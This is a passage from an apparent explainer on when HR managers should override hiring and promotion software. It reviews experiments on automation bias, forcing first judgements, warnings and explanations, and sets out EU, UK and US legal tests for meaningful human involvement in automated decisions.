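This is good evidence for formulas but less direct evidence against overrides, because the studies compared formulas with human judgement and generally didn't test managers who see a formula's answer and occasionally depart from it. The formulas also combined information, such as ability tests and interview ratings, that researchers had checked against later performance. Being software isn't enough to justify the same confidence in a language model that scores CVs. Laya, one of the models that Ul Haq and colleagues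 tested, was barely better than chance at recognising suitable CVs, so an employer that prevented managers from overriding it would make them follow bad recommendations.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers at 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

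New hires stayed about 25% longer after a site adopted the test, which mattered to firms where the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. The test increased job tenure by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at sites one standard deviation above the average.

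Managers might have been accepting shorter tenure in exchange for more productive workers. The researchers could check output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that exceptions raised it.

Managers sometimes passed over applicants one month and hired them later. Greens who had to wait stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds first was clearer. Greens who had to wait stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who had to wait stayed about 12% longer.

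The main weakness is that the data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an override. The results held for groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely. But the firms didn't assign discretion at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

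The study compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so even if exceptions did cause the shorter tenures, the best number isn't necessarily zero. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit discretion for managers who make frequent exceptions, but warn that limits could demoralise managers and harm the decisions of those with useful private information.

### The case for easy overrides

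Overrides can catch mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment, people who saw only the software's top answer beat the software by rejecting some of its errors. If they had been required to accept every answer, they would have done worse.

A manager may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose software recommends an employee for promotion to a post in Leeds, but the employee told her manager yesterday that she is moving to Spain. The manager would be right to override the recommendation, even though formulas beat people on average. Kuncel and colleagues' results show that extra information doesn't guarantee better judgement, but overriding a recommendation because of one decisive fact is a narrower task than reassessing the whole application.

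Private information may be worth more in some jobs than in others. Hoffman and colleagues studied people who did simple tasks alone, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues note that managers' judgement may be more valuable for complex, skilled work, and that managers who work with their hires have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs.

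Responsibility is another reason to allow overrides. A manager who dismisses someone has to explain the decision to that person, and she can't do so honestly if she disagreed with it and had no power to change it. A later section covers whether the law requires her to have that power. People also feel less autonomous when they have no choice, as Faas and colleagues found in their study of drone supervisors.

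Managers may also refuse to use software that they can't overrule. *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions* (Budzynski, 2022) describes a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which students used a formula more if they could adjust its predictions. How much they could adjust them didn't matter, so a little freedom may be enough. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer's overview of research on hiring and admissions, *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, likewise reports that decision-makers use algorithms more when they keep some autonomy.

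Training may improve decisions less than giving people some autonomy over an algorithm. According to a summary of Neumann's dissertation by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school in psychometrics, training had a short-lived effect on evidence-based decisions. In three studies, people with some autonomy in designing or using an algorithm viewed it more positively and made better decisions.

### How much accuracy does autonomy cost?

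*The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* describes a trade-off in which fixed rules predict better than holistic judgement, but people are more likely to use a rule that leaves them some choice.

Budzynski's master's thesis measured this trade-off. Its 269 online participants, who all reported hiring experience, predicted how well 40 real airline ticket agents would perform. A supervisor had rated the agents' work three months after they started. Participants had each agent's scores on an ability test, a personality questionnaire and an unstructured interview, which the fixed rule weighted at 53%, 28% and 19%.

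| Method | Average correlation with later performance | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 0.16 | −0.27 to 0.42 |
| Own judgement after seeing the rule's prediction | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.44 |
| A rule with weights the participant chose | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| The fixed rule | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who could adjust the rule's predictions were somewhat less accurate than the rule alone, but they beat unaided judgement by a larger margin. An adjustable rule is clearly better than a fixed one that managers would ignore. A few people who adjusted the predictions beat the rule, but with only 40 agents to judge, some would do so by luck.

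The thesis didn't confirm that autonomy makes people more willing to use a rule. Participants rated their willingness between 3.2 and 3.5 out of 5 with every method, and the differences could easily be due to chance. They had read beforehand that such rules are more accurate than intuition and that adjusting them usually makes predictions worse, which may have made the fixed rule more acceptable. The groups also ended up uneven, with 43 to 93 people in each, so they may have contained different kinds of people.

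Letting managers choose the weights is an attractive compromise because it gives them influence without letting them treat each applicant differently. A manager who thinks interviews matter more can increase their weight for everyone. Suppose A scored 90 on a test and 70 in the interview, while C scored 70 and 88. With equal weights, A wins by 80 to 79. If the manager raises the interview's weight to 60%, C wins by 80.8 to 78. A manager who already prefers C could adjust the weights until C ranks first, and no override would appear in the log. Managers should therefore set the weights before they see the applicants.

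### When other people can see who follows the software

Records of overrides can make people reluctant to disagree with software, but people can also worry about appearing to depend on it. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work.

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI's answer and, if it differed, could switch to it or keep the original choice. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10 and knew that the firm, guided by an HR specialist's evaluation, would invite 30% of them back at double the pay.

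The specialist would see how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see about them. They also knew the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate each worker would be in another session with the same AI.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55% | 56% |
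| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which the worker switched | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Visibility therefore led people to override the AI more often, from about 17 to about 21 times per 100 images, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Both groups would have done better on average by always accepting the AI's answer, although about a quarter of the workers in the first group were more accurate than the AI.

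Almog explains the effect with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the worker's own answer is right and *κ* the chance that the AI's is. Someone who wants to be as accurate as possible switches whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she switches only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*,

where *λ* is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. With an 85% accurate AI and a penalty worth 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, although the AI is more likely to be right. A penalty for overriding would work in reverse. With the same AI and a 10-point penalty, she would keep her own answer only if she were more than 95% sure of it.

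The workers didn't become better at deciding when to switch. Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the results of the group whose switching was hidden. That group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the other group's 20.3. This is a reason to doubt that social pressure on HR managers would remove mainly their bad overrides, though the experiment tested pressure in the opposite direction.

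The workers' fear was realistic. Almog later asked 93 of them to rate profiles of other workers, with a bonus that depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's rating by about one point, while an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36 points. The raters may have taken frequent switching as a sign of poor first choices, though these mattered only if the worker failed to correct them, because the next job came with the same AI.

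Some workers learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but this reassurance didn't make them avoid the AI any less. They often explained that it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Budzynski's participants were also concerned about their image. Those who used the fixed rule expected colleagues to see them as less competent (3.8 out of 5) than those who used their own judgement did (4.4).

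Logging overrides could lead HR managers to override recommendations less often if their director regards frequent overrides as a refusal to follow the evidence, or more often if the director regards frequent acceptance as laziness. An employer needs the log to check its software and its decisions, but it can keep individual override rates out of performance reviews and tell managers that it has done so.

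### Asking for a reason

Requiring a reason for an override could make a manager check the evidence or give up on overriding. Malin and colleagues' experiment is mildly discouraging, because people who read that they would have to justify their decisions afterwards chose no better than others. But that reminder applied to every decision, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only overrides need a reason.

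An employer could test how asking for reasons affects overrides by giving managers one of three forms at random. Managers would give no reason on the first form, a reason only for overrides on the second, and a reason for every decision on the third. The cases should have agreed answers, such as whether an applicant meets the stated requirements, so that the employer can count corrected errors as well as overrides. Suppose managers make 15 overrides per 100 cases and correct 10 errors with the first form, but make eight overrides and correct four errors with the second. If the software is right 80% of the time, accuracy is 85% with the first form and 80% with the second. An employer that counted only overrides could mistake the second form for a success.

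The question on the override form also matters. Managers can easily type "better fit" as a reason, but nobody can check it. Asking "What did the software miss or get wrong?" encourages an answer that can be checked, such as "It didn't recognise her overseas nursing licence". If 12 of 15 overrides mention overseas licences, the employer should correct the software instead of collecting more forms.

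### What override rates can show

An override rate is the share of recommendations that people depart from. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't prove that managers are using their own judgement because, like an acceptance rate, it leaves out what they thought before they saw the recommendation.

| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations she initially disagreed with | 5 | 40 |
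| Recommendations she overrode | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreements in which she gave way | 0% | 88% |

The first recruiter never changed her mind, while the second nearly always did.

Override rates from different companies may also measure different things. Suppose ten people apply for three jobs, and the test rates five green, three yellow and two red. The manager hires two greens and a yellow, so one hire in three (33%) went against the test. Hoffman and colleagues instead count the pairs in which a lower-rated applicant was hired ahead of a higher-rated one. The manager hired one yellow ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. She could have made at most 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3 / 19 = 16%. The average exception rate in their study was 22%, which doesn't mean that 22% of hires went against the test.

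Some apparent overrides happen for reasons other than disagreement with the recommendation. The recommended candidate may have taken another job, or the employer may have cancelled the vacancy. A log should record these cases separately, along with any edits to scores or inputs.

An override rate is much more informative when the employer also knows how accurate the software is. Suppose an audit finds that 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations were wrong. If managers overrode only two of the 1,000, they accepted at least 98 wrong recommendations. If they overrode 300, at least 200 of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Either result would justify a closer look at how managers decide, but without the audit, neither rate would show whether they were overriding too little or too much.

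An employer can also compare its own override rates over time and between groups of applicants. If the rate falls sharply in the month when a new form starts requiring a reason for each override, the form is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in the software. Suppose the software rejects 200 men and 200 women for similar jobs, and managers overturn the rejections of 20 men but only eight women. The overall override rate of 7% would not show this difference. The managers may have had good reasons in each case, but the employer should read those 28 files and a sample of the other rejections.

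## Judging first, explanations and warnings

An employer can also influence how much a manager thinks before she accepts a recommendation. It can make her form her own judgment before she sees the recommendation, explain the software's reasoning, warn her about errors or show her no recommendation at all. In experiments, making people think first has changed some decisions. Explanations and warnings have more often changed how people rate the software or their own work.

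### Before, after or on request

A recruiter can use a ranking to check her own choice only if she chooses before she sees it. A laboratory experiment in Germany compared showing people a ranking before and after they judged job applicants. The 122 participants, mostly students, played hiring managers at a telecoms company. In each of five rounds, they chose a sales manager from six applicants, who had each recorded a self-presentation of about a minute. One group saw a ranking of the applicants as high, medium or low fit before listening to the recordings. Another group chose an applicant, then saw the ranking and could change their choice. A third group saw no ranking.

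The ranking did not clearly improve choices, whether participants saw it before or after making a first choice, partly because most participants in every group chose one of the best applicants by the fourth round. It also saved no detectable time. People who saw the ranking after choosing were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew more. But the ranking agreed with their first choice 84% of the time, so they may have just enjoyed the confirmation. Because the ranking was always right, the experiment provides no evidence that judging first protects against the software's errors.

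### Forcing a first judgement

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested that protection with a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, where a step such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. The forcing took three forms. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion immediately and some had no AI. Everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation. The table shows how well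 participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This implies that accuracy fell by about 5 points on the meals the AI got right, so forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. Even with forcing, people were much less accurate on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its suggestions.

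The three forms of forcing did not differ detectably. Hiding the recommendation until the manager clicks a button may therefore work about as well as requiring a first answer, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the most effective designs were the least popular, but the evidence for this is mixed. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, and the forcing groups found the system more complex. However, average trust and liking were not significantly lower in the forcing groups. The benefit of forcing was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised the share of completely correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

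Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

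That paper also counts asking people to consider alternatives or give reasons as forcing measures. Buçinca and colleagues tested neither, so their result only weakly supports requiring written reasons for disagreement.

### What a warning changes

*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, reports further results from Malin and colleagues' dashboard experiment. Participants twice picked the best five of ten applicants. About a third of the participants first read that similar systems had made errors and were told to check all relevant information.

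The warning made people examine applicants more closely. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds.

The extra checking did not clearly lead to better selections. People who read the warning picked an average of 4.4 of the five suitable applicants in each task, while those with basic instructions picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. The experiment was small, so a benefit is still possible. For the first task, the data are consistent with anything from 0.1 fewer suitable applicants to 0.7 more.

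The warning was also vague. In the second task, it sent people to the chatbot conversations rather than the profile pages, where they could have found the planted errors. One error was that the dashboard had not recognised an applicant's academic title. A warning that named this weakness, such as "Check qualifications yourself", might have been more useful, but nobody tested one.

People who read the warning rated the quality of their decisions at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for those with basic instructions. But two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. Anyone who checked more would score higher on those questions, however well they chose. The reminder of legal responsibility, which had not improved selections, did not detectably raise self-ratings.

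Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much the opening screen summarised applicants' data. Some participants saw one match percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with separate ratings spent longer on that screen (181 seconds against 106 in the first task) because they had three ratings to read instead of one, but they did not look further into the applicants' details or choose better. The abstract recommends both warnings and less summarised data to "reduce automation bias and enhance decision quality", but participants' selections don't support the claim about quality.

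Another kind of preparation is the implicit association test, which Norton recommends taking seriously. Taking the test changed whom people chose but had no detectable effect on how far they followed the AI.

### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation should help a manager notice when the software's reasoning is flawed. Five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees tested how people use advice on résumés, with and without explanations. Participants checked 16 two-page résumés against a list of requirements for a head of quality management. Half of the applicants met the requirements, and the advice was correct for three-quarters of all applicants.

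People without advice got about 70% of the résumés right, and wrong advice consistently pushed accuracy below that level. Based on the study's rounded totals, people seem to have followed roughly 40% to 50% of the wrong recommendations. But people without advice were wrong about 30% of the time anyway, so the advice probably caused an extra 10 to 20 mistakes per 100 wrong recommendations. The 242 HR employees showed much the same pattern as the students.

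Three of the experiments added explanations. In two, colours marked the words that had most influenced the software's recommendation, and one of these experiments gave participants unlimited time. In the third, a bar for each requirement showed how fully the applicant met it. The bars should have exposed some errors, because an "unsuitable" verdict contradicts a full set of green bars.

None of the explanations significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The bars made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who spotted an error felt surer about rejecting the advice. But accuracy didn't improve, so some of that confidence may have been misplaced. All three experiments with explanations used students, only some of whom had worked in HR. The researchers thought this reasonable because HR employees and students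 had behaved similarly in the earlier experiments.

### Do HR managers understand the explanations?

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a plain dashboard that ranked applicants, then a version with one of three explanations. "Important features" showed what had influenced the result, "What if?" showed what would have to change for a different result, and "Ranking criteria" described the software's general rules. The managers rated both versions and answered five factual questions about each, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could also answer "you can't tell", which was sometimes correct.

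Each explanation raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The increase was clear only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. The next table shows how many of the five questions managers answered correctly before and after the explanation appeared.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
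| What if? | 2.9 → 2.4 | 2.6 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.7 → 2.2 | 2.7 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.0 |

The ranking criteria made all three groups' answers worse, even though managers rated that version more highly. Only managers with high AI knowledge who saw the important features clearly improved. Kalff and Simbeck are cautious about this result because these managers had started well below those with similar knowledge in the other groups. Some of their improvement may therefore be a return to normal, though their score of 3.4 is also the highest in the table.

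Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, and no group saw it twice, so tiredness could have caused some of the declines. The study is good evidence that managers can like an explanation without understanding the screen any better. But the managers made no hiring decisions, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have changed which applicants they chose.

### When explanations do help

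Explanations can improve decisions if they make it easy to check the AI for errors. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking it took less effort than doing the task alone.

Experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fit that pattern. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%. Another experiment used verbal logic questions, where a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, but the difference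 in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance.

People in the résumé experiments had little of this advantage, because checking the advice properly meant reading the résumé, which was already their task. An explanation such as "No nursing licence listed" takes a few seconds to check if the screen links to the right part of the application. "Limited leadership potential" takes much longer to check, and the recruiter may still not know whether it is true.

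### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also present evidence without a recommendation. For a promotion, it might list the evidence in each candidate's record that they can manage a budget and the evidence that they can't. Researchers call this hypothesis-driven support.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared ways of presenting AI support in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme connected some of them. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people saw its recommendation, with or without further help. Others saw no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty. A control group had no AI.

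Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but their mistakes did. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes:

Sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

Threshold: *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of true cases a person accepts, *F* is the share of false cases she accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *c* means she needs more evidence before she says yes.

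Suppose two recruiters each screen 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable applicants.

| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants invited | 60 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 20 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The two recruiters are equally accurate, but the first turns away twice as many suitable people and the second wastes twice as many interviews. An employer that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

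In the experiment, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI.

The lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". People without AI were very reluctant to say yes (*c* was about 1.16), and an employer worried about missing good applicants might welcome a lower threshold, though it would still need to know that the screen had caused the change.

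Software can also leave the choice of evidence to the manager. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that summarised only people's own notes. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, noted what seemed important and could ask for a summary. The assistant then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know.

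In two experiments with 54 people each, participants made more accurate and more confident decisions with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts appeared unpredictably. Taking notes and pausing to think may have helped as much as the assistant's summaries. In hiring, an assistant like this would not steer a manager towards any candidate, but it would leave out anything she had not written down.

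### Recommendations for doubtful cases

Managers don't need help with every case, so good software might concentrate on the ones they find difficult. McLaughlin and Spiess registered a plan to test this with 1,500 people in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023). They report the results in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026).

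Each participant decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each person wanted, and the software used only the person's personality type. All of the engineers, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

The standard software recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. A second version applied the same rule only to applicants who weren't engineers, because participants already knew to hire the engineers.

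To see why this can help, suppose ten applicants share a personality type. Five are engineers, all of them good. The other five want other jobs, and only one of them is good. Because six of the ten are good, the standard software recommends hiring all ten, and a manager who agrees is right about six. The second version recommends hiring none. A manager who hires the engineers anyway and follows the advice for the rest is right about nine. If she follows it for all ten, she is right about only four.

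In the experiment, people did better with recommendations aimed at the doubtful cases than with standard ones. People using the best version also did better than both people without software and the software alone. This is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles, in only 16 of which people assisted by software did better than both.

The evidence for withholding recommendations is weaker. Of the software versions aimed at doubtful cases, one made a recommendation for every applicant, while another made none for two of the five personality types. The overall finding therefore supports tailoring recommendations to what managers don't know, whether or not some are withheld. Participants also had a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of how their software worked. Real managers rarely know so precisely where their own judgement is reliable.

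*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* considers the reverse arrangement, in which the AI decides alone when it strongly favours one answer and a person decides the rest. On the visual puzzles, this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people whose answers it used. The researchers calculated this afterwards, so the result doesn't show how people would behave if they handled only the cases the AI passed to them.

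### The cost in time

Recruiters with hundreds of applications can't spend much longer on each one. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Over 200 applications, that difference would add 65 minutes. A 30-second wait before each recommendation would add 100 minutes.

Judging first can use up even more of the time software is meant to save, because the recruiter has to read applications she would otherwise have skipped. At the pace of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, reading only the software's top 30 applications takes 10 minutes, while reading all 200 takes 67. Judging first is easier to justify for a promotion, a dismissal or a final choice among five candidates, where there are few cases and a mistake does more harm.

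For large applicant pools, an employer could hide the recommendation on a random 20 of the 200 applications until the recruiter has made her own decision. This would take about seven minutes. She would have to read some applications the software had ranked low, and the employer would have a record of her judgment before she saw the recommendation. After ten vacancies, the employer would have 200 of these decisions and could count how often she changed her mind after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction.

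## When human review counts as a human decision in law

A record of what a recruiter decided before seeing the recommendation could also help the employer's lawyers. Several laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person made it or only approved the software's output.

Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the power to change the outcome considers the case, using more than the software's output, before deciding. An approval is only a formal sign-off if the software's output remains the only real basis for the decision. An employer's log may record both in the same way, as an approval with a time.

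The legal effect of human involvement also varies by jurisdiction. It can mean that a law's restrictions don't apply to a decision, or it can be something the law requires.

| Rule | Effect of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Takes the decision outside the restriction | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Is compulsory | Applies to employment systems from 2 December 2027 |
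| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Takes the decision outside the special safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Takes the tool outside the law if its output carries little enough weight | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy regulations | Takes the tool outside the rules on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Can help show that the tool had no material influence | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement in doubt |

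### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a decision, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

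Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employer can't avoid these rules just by having someone click "approve". Routinely applying the software's results without any actual influence on them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to a work dispute in April 2023. Uber had removed several drivers from its app for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions.

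### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

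The same reasoning could apply to hiring software. If a vendor gives an applicant a fit score of 69 and the employer rejects everyone below 70, the vendor may have made an automated decision about the applicant, even though one of the employer's recruiters entered the rejection.

The ruling leaves open what counts as "strongly". Rejecting almost everyone with a low score would probably be enough, but a recruiter who rejects 60% of low scorers could be following the score or judging the applications herself. The case also involved one company passing a score to another. If an employer runs its own model, the question is only whether anyone at the company was meaningfully involved before the company rejected the applicant.

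### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which generally include those used to select job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, and evaluate workers' performance. An employer that gives its recruiters a real say in decisions must still meet the Act's other requirements.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

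- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest aim. A supplier could reasonably claim to have dealt with the bias by adding a warning about errors to its screen, though the warning might not clearly improve anyone's choices, as in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. The power to override is more concrete, but Article 14 does not limit how much work an override may take, so it is unclear whether requiring a written reason or a director's signature would be too much.

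The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out employers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work. Employers must tell job applicants when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about those applicants.

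Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour. Article 26 lets employers organise their own resources, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. This division of labour is awkward because the supplier has to design against automation bias, but the employer controls the workload that encourages it.

These employment rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated hiring decisions.

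### The UK's new wording

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", though ministers can add detail by regulation.

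Unlike EU law, UK law now lets employers make most significant decisions automatically without a contract, a law or consent to justify them. As safeguards, employers must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said in AI guidance predating the 2025 Act that a reviewer's involvement must be active and not a token gesture. She must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. She also needs the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. A recruiter who moves the software's top 15% to interview "almost blindly", as one put it to Surati and colleagues, would not meet that description, even if she felt responsible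 for the decision.

### New York City counts the weight of the score

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

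The city's rules limit "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, the tool is covered. Changing the weights to 30%, 40% and 30% means the tool is no longer covered, unless the employer uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Many recruiters never write down any weights, so there are none to compare.

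Written weights can also understate how much the score matters. Suppose software scores range from 40 to 95 while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75. With the second set of weights, the software can separate two applicants by up to 0.30 × 55 = 16.5 points, and the interview by up to 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. The software would outweigh the interview in most decisions, even though its written weight is lower.

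### California's three conditions

California's new privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, summarises the test, human involvement requires a reviewer who

1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
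2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

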